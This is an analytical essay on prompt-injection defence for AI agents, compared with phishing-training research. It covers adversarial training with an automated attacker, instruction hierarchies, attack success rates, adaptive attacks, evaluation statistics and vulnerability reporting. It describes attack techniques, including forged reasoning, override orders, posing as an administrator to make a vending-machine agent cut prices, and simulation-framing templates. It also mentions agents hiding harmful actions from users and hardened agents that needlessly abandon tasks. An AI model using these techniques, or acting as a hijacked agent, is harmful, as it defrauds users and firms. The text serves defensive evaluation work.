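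Comparing trained and untrained people is misleading if only those who clicked were trained, because the two groups differed from the start. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using records from 17 campaigns and 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one simulated e-mail, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. This simple comparison makes the training appear to increase clicking.

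A common statistical method, which compares each employee with their own average, gave the opposite result, that a click lowered the chance of clicking next time by almost nine percentage points. Hydari and colleagues reject this as an artefact of applying the method to a short series of repeated choices. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, they estimate that a click raises the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most repeat clicking to those lasting differences rather than to employees' earlier experiences.

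Everyone in those records who clicked also saw a training page, so even the adjusted figure doesn't show what the page contributed. The researchers found that repeat clicking almost disappeared after pages that combined an appeal to emotion with clear instructions for reporting an e-mail. This is worth testing properly, but it is hard to draw a conclusion from only 17 pages that differed in several ways at once.

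Much of the favourable literature has these weaknesses. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers, most of which report benefits. Most of them did not use an experimental design, and the most common approach was to test people before and after training. Laboratory studies have a further problem because their participants have set aside time to be trained. Participants in one such study, cited by Ho and colleagues, spent 15 minutes on the material, while the typical employee at the medical centre spent less than 10 seconds.

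*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that organisations report phishing simulations the way medical researchers report randomised trials. The most useful item would be a diagram showing how many people the researchers assigned to each group, how many received the e-mails and how many they analysed. Readers could then see whether a troublesome department had dropped out before the analysis.

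### What protects organisations instead

The trial in which training appeared to do harm also produced one of the clearest successes. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun randomly split participants into three equal groups. One group saw a short warning above each simulated phishing e-mail that the message looked suspicious. Another saw a longer warning that listed the reasons, such as a link that led somewhere other than it claimed. The third saw no warning.

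People performed 2,994 dangerous actions without warnings, 998 with the short warning and 893 with the long one. Both warnings therefore cut dangerous actions by about two thirds or slightly more, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. One line of text at the right moment achieved a reduction that a page of advice after the event could not, which fits the finding that staff mostly lack attention, not knowledge.

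In practice the benefit would probably be smaller. The company put these warnings only on its own simulated e-mails, so staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter would also flag some legitimate messages, which teaches people to ignore its warnings, and would miss some fraudulent ones. Even with a warning, the person being deceived still decides what to do.

Staff can also protect one another by reporting suspicious e-mails. The same company added a reporting button to its e-mail program. Participants reported only about 9% of the simulated e-mails, but one report can be enough to alert an organisation. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of the e-mail's arrival and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one of them would very probably do so within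 five minutes.

The reports were accurate enough to use. About 68% concerned malicious messages, or 79% if spam is included. More than 21,000 employees had the button, but an automated system sorted their reports first and left the IT department about one and a half e-mails a day to examine. In the last five months, staff reports pointed to 252 large, real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 e-mails, that had got past the company's filters.

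Reporting a phishing e-mail cannot protect people who have already clicked on it. Rozema and Davis compared the first report with the first click for 17 simulated e-mails that received both. The report came first for nine, typically by about half an hour, which would be long enough for an automatic system to remove the message from other inboxes. For the other eight, somebody clicked before anyone reported the message. Training made no significant difference to which came first.

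A third kind of protection makes an employee's mistake less useful to the attacker. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more for their money from password managers and hardware login keys than from training, although they tested neither tool. A password manager fills in a password only on the website it belongs to, so it leaves the box empty on a convincing copy of that site, though the employee can still type the password by hand.

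The most secure form of hardware security key closes that gap too. To log in, the employee needs a small device that signs a message from the website. The signature covers the site's address, so the real site will reject any signature that a fake site obtains. The employee has no code to read out or type in the wrong place.

In the trial of reminders, about a quarter of the 4,554 participants entered login details on at least one of the three fake pages. If the company's accounts had required login keys, an attacker could not have got into any of them with the stolen password alone. Like the parameterised query, a login key works however thoroughly the attacker has fooled the person, but it removes only one class of attack. Three of the eight e-mails in the 2022 trial used a malicious attachment instead of a fake website, and a login key would not have stopped those.

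It also would not stop a clerk from paying the false invoice in case B. None of these trials tested that kind of fraud. The company in the 2022 trial had planned a simulated e-mail posing as a request from the chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff. The evidence about clicks and passwords is therefore only indirect evidence about payment fraud. The equivalent protection against payment fraud is to confirm important requests through a second channel, as the NCSC recommends, or to have the payment system block transfers to unfamiliar accounts.

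### From employees to agents

The Decoder objected to comparing prompt injection with scams partly on the grounds that organisations can train people to resist phishing. These trials remove much of that contrast, because the training organisations give accounts for little of their protection. Measures that catch mistakes, alert others to them or make them harmless work better.

If training cannot stop clerks from sometimes clicking phishing links, a firm needs to limit the harm those clicks can do. An AI assistant will sometimes believe a false invoice, so the firm needs to limit the resulting harm there too. This holds whether or not clerks and assistants are deceived in the same way.

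Training a language model against attacks is not necessarily as weak as training employees. Training failed in these trials largely because most employees never received it, those who did closed the page, and those who knew the advice were too busy to apply it. None of these reasons applies to a model, since a developer can train it on every example and it cannot skip any. Training might still fail with models for other reasons, such as attackers changing their methods in response, but only tests on models can show whether it does.

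The lesson about control groups applies more directly to AI systems. If a vendor announces that fewer attacks succeed since its latest update, the attacks may have become easier to resist, just as the e-mails may have in a phishing programme. The vendor can rule this out by sending exactly the same messages to the old and new versions of the model, a test no employer can run on its staff. A firm deciding whether to trust the update should ask for both results.

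## What training against attacks achieves with models

Developers teach a model to resist prompt injection mainly through adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training. They collect injections that work on the model, then give it ordinary tasks with one of those injections in the material it has to read. The model earns a reward if it finishes the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The developers then look for attacks that beat the improved model and train it again on those.

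The reward has to depend on whether the model completes the user's task as well as on whether it resists the attack. Otherwise an invoice assistant could earn the full reward by never opening an e-mail.

### Training with an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to others. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to avoid this by training a second model, also called GPT-Red, to invent attacks.

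If the target, or defender, were an invoice assistant, one round would go roughly as follows. The assistant starts an ordinary task, and when it opens the mailbox, software pauses it and lets GPT-Red rewrite one e-mail with a goal such as obtaining private data. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and revises them based on how it reacts. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the software checks that it changes only what a real outsider could, which includes the text of an e-mail but not how the mail program works. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task, and both models learn from the result.

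GPT-Red's early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. As the defenders improved, it turned to subtler attacks, including forged passages in the style of the defender's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness. GPT-Red also beat an AI agent that was not part of its training and that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

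OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each main model since GPT-5.2. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models.

### Ranking instructions by source

A model also has to learn whose instructions to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, so that they learn to follow the higher-ranked source. OpenAI ranks the system above the application's developer, the developer above the user, and text from tools last, including any e-mail that an invoice assistant opens.

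Writing the ranking into the system prompt would be much easier than training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* tested this too, and training worked far better, although combining the two sometimes worked best. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a similar result from a later benchmark, in which models did much worse when sources conflicted and stating the ranking hardly helped.

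Models can learn one part of the ranking without the rest. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 37 versions of language models on 2,336 scenarios. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that, in this test, models that reliably put system instructions above the user's were not necessarily good at handling conflicts in tool outputs, such as a command injected into an e-mail. It also cites an experiment in which a model could identify a forged claim of authority but, in some configurations, still did what the forger wanted.

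None of this helps in case B, because the false invoice contains no instruction to rank.

### Published success rates

Developers report prompt injection success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The figures below come from VentureBeat, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a later one.

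| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | "Very strong" attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General injection test from Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
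| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Attacks through material the agent reads | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

Most of these rows are not comparable. The two Gray Swan tests may have used different attacks, for example, so the fall from 33.6% after ten attempts to 2.0% after fifteen could partly reflect an easier test. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder because it uses the same test for both. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic lists prompt injection as the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most. By contrast, attack success rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92% in November 2025.

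Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try many times. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that the model's failures were concentrated in certain situations and that others were hard to attack. The success rate also depends on the agent's task, as the gap between coding and screen control for Opus 4.6 shows.

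Some of the published progress comes from added safeguards rather than from training the model. In browser tests that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts when the model had no other protection, and in 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5, an older model, the rates were 13.8% without the safeguards and 1.9% with them. The safeguards therefore reduced the success rate more than the change of model did, but a firm that builds its own agent on the model might not get them.

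OpenAI's figures differ sharply by type of attack. TechRepublic reports that only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but in a direct attack the user is the attacker. The 3.77% rate is the relevant one for a firm worried about strangers' e-mails. OpenAI also describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but jailbreaks also come from the user, so this doesn't show that strangers find Astra harder to hijack.

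The best evidence that training helped comes from running the same test on successive models. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack OpenAI's models in the same scenarios, and the attacks' success rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, where it was below 4%. In chat, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that used forged reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

OpenAI also withheld some kinds of task from training, including all coding by agents, and it trained GPT-5.6 on only the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The model's success rates on these harder tests were above 50%, and the highest was 89%. Grading errors account for some of the failures. Still, a model that fails against fewer than 4% of attacks in one test can fail against far more when the tester chooses strong attacks or the task is unfamiliar.

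Dziemian (2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once. OpenAI later replayed attacks from the competition against GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. This is an improvement, but the participants wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to revise them for the new one.

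### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

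Their automated attacks used a program that proposed several attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best to generate the next batch. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together beat every scenario.

Three of the defences relied on training, while others used special prompts, filters or hidden tests. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one of the trained defences, MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Another, StruQ, failed in every case the team tried. Many of the successful attacks on trained models got around the ranking of sources by imitating system instructions, which rank higher.

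Other studies support the general result. Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates consistently above 50%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained an attacker that succeeded 21.88% of the time against a MetaSecAlign model that had resisted every template-based attack. The same defence has looked almost perfect, moderately good or useless, depending on the attacker. A vendor that reports only its results on fixed attacks can therefore overstate how well its defence works, just as an organisation can overstate its staff's resistance to phishing by testing them with easy e-mails.

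Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed knowledge of the defence. They tested whether each defence could be broken at all, which is a harsher standard than how often a fraudster would break it. They would also expect this kind of trained defence to fail because, they point out, training against a fixed set of attacks never produced lasting robustness in image recognition. Continually optimising the attacks against the model during training did work there, but only against the type of attack used.

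GPT-Red comes much closer to that approach, since it developed its attacks against defenders that were being trained to resist them. MetaSecAlign's failure is therefore weak evidence against GPT-5.6's robustness. But most of OpenAI's evidence comes from the same automated attacker that supplied the training. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never generates, and they describe robustness as "far from solved".

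### Thousands of copies of the same attack

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which collecting as many working attacks as possible backfired. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

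The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 difficult tasks, using three attacks that neither had encountered. Against the most effective attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller one failed on 11.

The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already beat the untrained model on them, so the failure rates apply to known weak spots, not everyday use. The gap of eight tasks could also be due to chance, but that is less likely because the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried.

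They attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick across tasks. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks is shown the same few techniques thousands of times and may learn nothing about others.

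OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained an attacker against a single defender, because the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, pushed the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

The university researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new technique. It also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded more often, but in no more than 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on any of the three models in that test.

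This is far better than either earlier collection achieved, although PIPETTE changes both the attacks and what the agent learns to check, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. The check resembles the authorisation check that Xu and colleagues wrote into a system prompt, except that here the model learns it in training. An agent that checks whether an action serves the request doesn't need to recognise the attacker's technique, which may be why the training also helps against new attacks.

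### Models and staff compared

Training has produced much larger improvements in models than in employees. At UC San Diego Health, it lowered employees' failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The fraud training in *SEA* lowered a small model's failure rate from 84.3% to 38.8%. The model had more room to improve, since most employees did not click on most e-mails even without training. It also received the whole lesson, which few employees did.

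Both people and models can remain vulnerable to new attacks after training. At the hospital, training made no clear difference to clicks on the most tempting e-mail. MetaSecAlign did well on familiar attacks but failed almost completely on adaptive ones. GPT-5.6 and PIPETTE coped better with attacks they had not seen, probably because their training was more varied, but neither resisted them all. In both the phishing trials and the tests on models, success against past attacks is weak evidence of success against future ones.

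People may forget their training, and the trial in Switzerland suggests that it helps them mostly as a reminder. A model doesn't forget its training, because it stays the same until its developer updates it, but its protection can still become outdated as attackers improve. GPT-5.5 had trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, yet the finished version could reliably break it.

Training takes up staff's working time, while its main risk to a model's normal work is excessive caution. Zorz explains that agents hardened by standard methods can learn to stop whenever something looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE's training avoided this with Qwen3-4B, which afterwards completed 64.95% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack, slightly more than the 61.86% before. The computing costs are high for a developer like OpenAI, but it can spread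 them over all its customers.

One successful round of training improves every copy of a model, including those used by firms that have never thought about prompt injection. But if the training missed a weakness, a firm that rents the model usually has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

These advantages support the software view that vendors should keep repairing their models, even though no repair so far has been complete. They apply mostly to hidden commands, as in case A. OpenAI's training mainly teaches a model to ignore text that tries to redirect it, and Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less practice with attacks spread over several messages, which is how many frauds work. A 2% or 4% injection rate is therefore not the chance that a finance manager's AI assistant will pay a false invoice.

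Training can therefore improve a model more than the phishing trials would lead us to expect. But an assistant, like a clerk, needs payment limits that still apply when it meets an attack its training did not cover.

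## Evaluation as a pass mark or as a failure rate

Suppose the vendor retrains the invoice assistant after the loss in case A and tells the finance manager that the problem is solved. The simplest check is to send the assistant the same message again and see whether it pays the right account. Software engineers call this a regression test, and they repeat it with every update in case the old fault returns. The test suits the software view because it has a pass mark, which the assistant meets if the known attack no longer works.

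Someone who holds the susceptibility view would expect the assistant to pass and learn little from the result, since the next fraudster will send a different message. They would rather know how often the assistant fails, against which attackers, after how many tries and at what cost. The failure rate means little without the conditions of the test.

### The chance of at least one failure

The number of tries matters because small failure rates add up. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the target resists it with probability 1 − p and resists k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore:

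1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this comes to about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and over 99% after five hundred.

The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health shows how well the formula fits people. Ho and colleagues list how many employees received each of the ten e-mails and what share of them clicked. Together, the figures come to about 147,900 e-mails for 19,789 people, or 7.5 each, with an average failure rate of 12.7%. If the clicks were independent, 1 − 0.873^7.5, or 64%, of staff should have clicked at least once. Allowing for the e-mails' different difficulty would raise this by about a point. The same assumption also predicts how many people should have clicked repeatedly:

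| E-mails clicked | Predicted share of staff | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 56% |
| At least two | 24% | 25.9% |
| At least three | 6% | 9.8% |
| At least four | 1% | 3.5% |

Fewer people than predicted clicked on any of the e-mails, but more than three times as many as predicted clicked on four or more. Failures therefore cluster in some people, who may be less careful than their colleagues or may open more of their e-mail.

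This clustering gives an organisation little protection, because an attacker can write to everyone. The Outlook password message fooled only 1.8% of recipients, but an attacker who sent it to 100 employees chosen at random would still have an 84% chance of at least one click.

### Why the formula misleads for models

The formula assumes independent attempts, but copies of a model share weaknesses, and repeated attempts on one copy are not independent either. Its estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

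Assuming that every attempt independently has the average chance of success overestimates the risk if the attacker keeps repeating attacks that the model resists well. In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo's simulated settings and tried to make the agent carry out five tasks for an attacker. On average, their attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, the success rate within 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The agent must have resisted some of the attacks nearly every time, so repeating those achieved little. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern in its developer's tests.

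The formula underestimates the risk if attackers learn from their failures. The strongest existing attack in CAISI's tests succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had set aside, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's set-up.

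Newer models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so neither figure describes an agent that a firm would buy today. But an evaluator who had put 11% into the formula would have used a number that one round of new attacks made obsolete.

### The 13-model competition

The fullest public evidence on how much models differ comes from Gray Swan's competition, whose attacks OpenAI later replayed against GPT-5.6. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which CAISI helped to analyse. Participants tried to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

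In each scenario, participants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an e-mail or a web page. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took that action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

All 13 models failed at least once in about 272,000 attack attempts, but attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A pass mark of no successful attacks would have failed every model and hidden the seventeenfold difference between the best and the worst. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that such comparisons can help users choose a model.

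Scores for general ability are a poor substitute for this kind of test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded less often against Kimi, at 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training affect its resistance to attacks more than its capability does.

Opus 4.5's failures were also clustered. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13 (35%). They didn't divide their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Opus 4.5's record is better than the average suggests for a firm whose agent works in one of the 24 settings where no attack succeeded, and worse for a firm in one of the other 13. Successes against every model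 kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

The headline rates depend on what the researchers counted. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria, such as hiding it from the user, in about half of those. If the harmful action is a payment to a fraudster, the 16% is closer to the rate the firm needs, although an agent that reports its mistake gives the finance manager a chance to recall the money.

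Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because real attackers usually know less about the target. But the bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the competition's participants. When Wallace and colleagues later replaced the human-written attacks in scenarios from the competition with new ones written by GPT-Red, the new attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human-written ones.

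Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, which keeps the test from becoming outdated but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. To show progress, a vendor would need to enter its old model alongside the new one.

### How attacks transfer between models

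After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

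Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for weak models. Some attacks needed hardly any changes to work in other scenarios and against other models. One participant wrote 63 versions of a single template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. Together, these versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

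When the researchers reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The formula doesn't account for this. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is an average over thousands of different attempts, but a fraudster who finds a message that works will reuse it. That message's chance of success is then closer to one in two than one in 200, and it is likely to be similar at every firm that uses the same model in much the same way.

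Attackers' practice on other models can also distort a comparison. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition with 22 models and warns that the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because it was added late. By then, participants had presumably refined their attacks on the other models.

Transfer also affects which attacks make a useful test. Attacks collected on a small open model may reveal little about a leading one, so a good test set has to include attacks that have beaten models at least as resistant as the one being tested. The competition's organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but failed against all the closed models (those whose makers don't release the weights). This was a sensible precaution against misuse, but any closed model in their tests would get a perfect score on that set.

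### Control conditions

Evaluators of AI agents can use a control group, as phishing research does, by running the same tasks with and without an attack. *INFUSE* did this with 19 models and recorded how much of the user's task each one completed in both conditions. Without the attack-free runs, an agent that can't do the work looks safe, and an evaluator can't tell whether the attack caused a task to go unfinished.

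The method of judging success has to be the same too. In INFUSE, the measured attack success rate was 19.6% with a language model as the judge and 15.4% with a set of fixed checks. Using the same judge for two systems isn't always enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time and a judge is right about 80% of the results for each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other.

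Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method could produce 392 responses to each harmful request and counted as successful if any of them was harmful, while the second had only one response. If each response had just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The researchers also asked an older Llama model the same harmful questions 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got a success rate of 83%. Anyone who reports the best of many attempts should therefore also report the success rate from repeating the request without a jailbreak.

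### Graded difficulty

*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) was a response to security chiefs who had to defend their training budgets because click rates in phishing exercises were high or erratic. Phishing e-mails that are harder to spot get more clicks, so the paper introduced a way to rate an e-mail's difficulty. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the current method.

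The rater first counts the cues that could give the e-mail away, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised link or a threat. There are 23 kinds of cue, and repeated instances count separately. Up to eight cues is "few", nine to fourteen is "some", and fifteen or more is "many".

The rater then scores how well the story fits the people receiving it, which the guide calls premise alignment. Four elements each get an even number from 0 to 8:

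- how closely the e-mail imitates a workplace process;
- how relevant it is to the recipients' work;
- how well it fits current events;
- how much it makes people worry about the consequences of not clicking.

A fifth score, for any training or warnings that the recipients have had about such e-mails, is subtracted from the total. A result of 18 or more is strong, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak. The two ratings together give the difficulty:

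| Cues | Strong premise | Medium premise | Weak premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

For the false invoice in case B, a rater might give 8 for imitating a workplace process, 8 for relevance to finance staff, 2 for current events and 6 for fear of missing a payment, then subtract 4 for earlier training. The total is 20, which counts as strong. A well-made invoice also has few cues, so the e-mail would be very difficult to detect. Another rater might choose somewhat different numbers, and Dawkins and Jacobs stress that raters need to be consistent to compare e-mails.

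AI evaluators could not adopt this scale unchanged. A missing logo is unlikely to matter much to a model, and a string of gibberish that no employee would act on can sometimes hijack a small model. Transfer results offer a better way to grade attacks, from those that beat only the weakest models (easy to resist) to those that beat Opus 4.5 (hard). A vendor could then report a failure rate for each grade, which would make it harder to improve the average by adding easy attacks.

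For agents, the counterpart of premise alignment is how closely the attacker's goal resembles the user's task. For example, an order to pay a different account fits the job of processing invoices better than an order to delete files does. The competition used only harmful actions related to the agent's task, and Dziemian and colleagues left it to future work to vary how close the resemblance is.

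### Harm as well as success

The five tasks in CAISI's 2025 tests ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The 57% average success rate weights them equally. CAISI found that the rates for individual tasks were well above or below that average, and that the data theft rarely worked. It warned against ignoring the theft for that reason, because it would do far more damage than the e-mail. Another task, running a malicious program, had both a high success rate and serious consequences.

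A firm can combine the failure rate and the size of the possible loss by estimating the expected loss. Suppose one assistant pays one in 100 fraudulent invoices but can send at most $500 per payment, and another pays only one in 1,000 but can send up to $50,000. On average, the first loses at most $5 per fraudulent invoice and the second up to $50. The second would rank as safer by attack success rate, even though its maximum expected loss is ten times higher.

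Organisations that run phishing simulations also record how many people report the e-mail, because a report can protect others. An evaluator could likewise record how often an agent warns its user about an attack, including attacks it failed to resist.

### What a zero shows

The formula also applies to tests in which no attack succeeds. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the true failure rate were 2.3% per scenario, a run of 129 without a failure would still happen about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore rules out failure rates above about 2.3% but not lower ones. For the 6,000 failed attempts to extract a secret from an AI assistant by e-mail, the limit would be about 0.05% if the attempts were independent.

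Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences that use prompts to keep the model focused on the user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. A near-zero success rate against fixed attacks shows only that those attacks fail, which is enough for a regression test.

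A success rate of zero can also mean that the attacker was too weak or that the test failed to register successes. Running the same attack on a target that ought to fail can check for both problems. *ACEA* (2026) pits an automated attacker against an automated defence that protects a target model. With the weakest defence, the attacker never succeeded against one target but succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against another. The attacker evidently worked, so the zero reflected the first target's resistance.

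A result of zero successful attacks is more informative if testers use several kinds of attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses three. The first shows the agent a fixed pop-up. The second revises its pages after each of up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. The third reuses pages refined against a different agent. Zero successes for the first attacker is little evidence of how the other two would do. For the invoice assistant, the third may be the most realistic, since a fraudster can practise on another product without alerting the firm.

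A pass mark does suit limits enforced outside the model. If ordinary software caps payments at $500, no message should get a larger payment through, whatever it does to the model. A tester can assume that an attacker already controls the assistant and order a payment of $501. If the payment goes through even once, the cap is defective, and the vendor can find and fix the fault.

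## Which reports get patched and which agents get released

Someone outside the vendor often finds a fault first. A customer might discover that the invoice assistant's payment cap fails for invoices in yen, or a researcher might find that a hidden line in an e-mail redirects a payment. Either would report it to the vendor, whose response depends on whether it accepts the finding as a vulnerability. The vendor would almost certainly accept the broken cap as one, but vendors treat reports like the researcher's much less consistently.

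### From a report to a CVE number

A CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. Whoever finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the vendor, which tries to reproduce it. If the vendor agrees that it is a vulnerability, an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers, often the vendor itself, assigns one. The public entry, usually published once a fix exists, names the affected product and describes the flaw. Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10. Customers' scanning software checks their installed programs against the catalogue and flags those that need an update.

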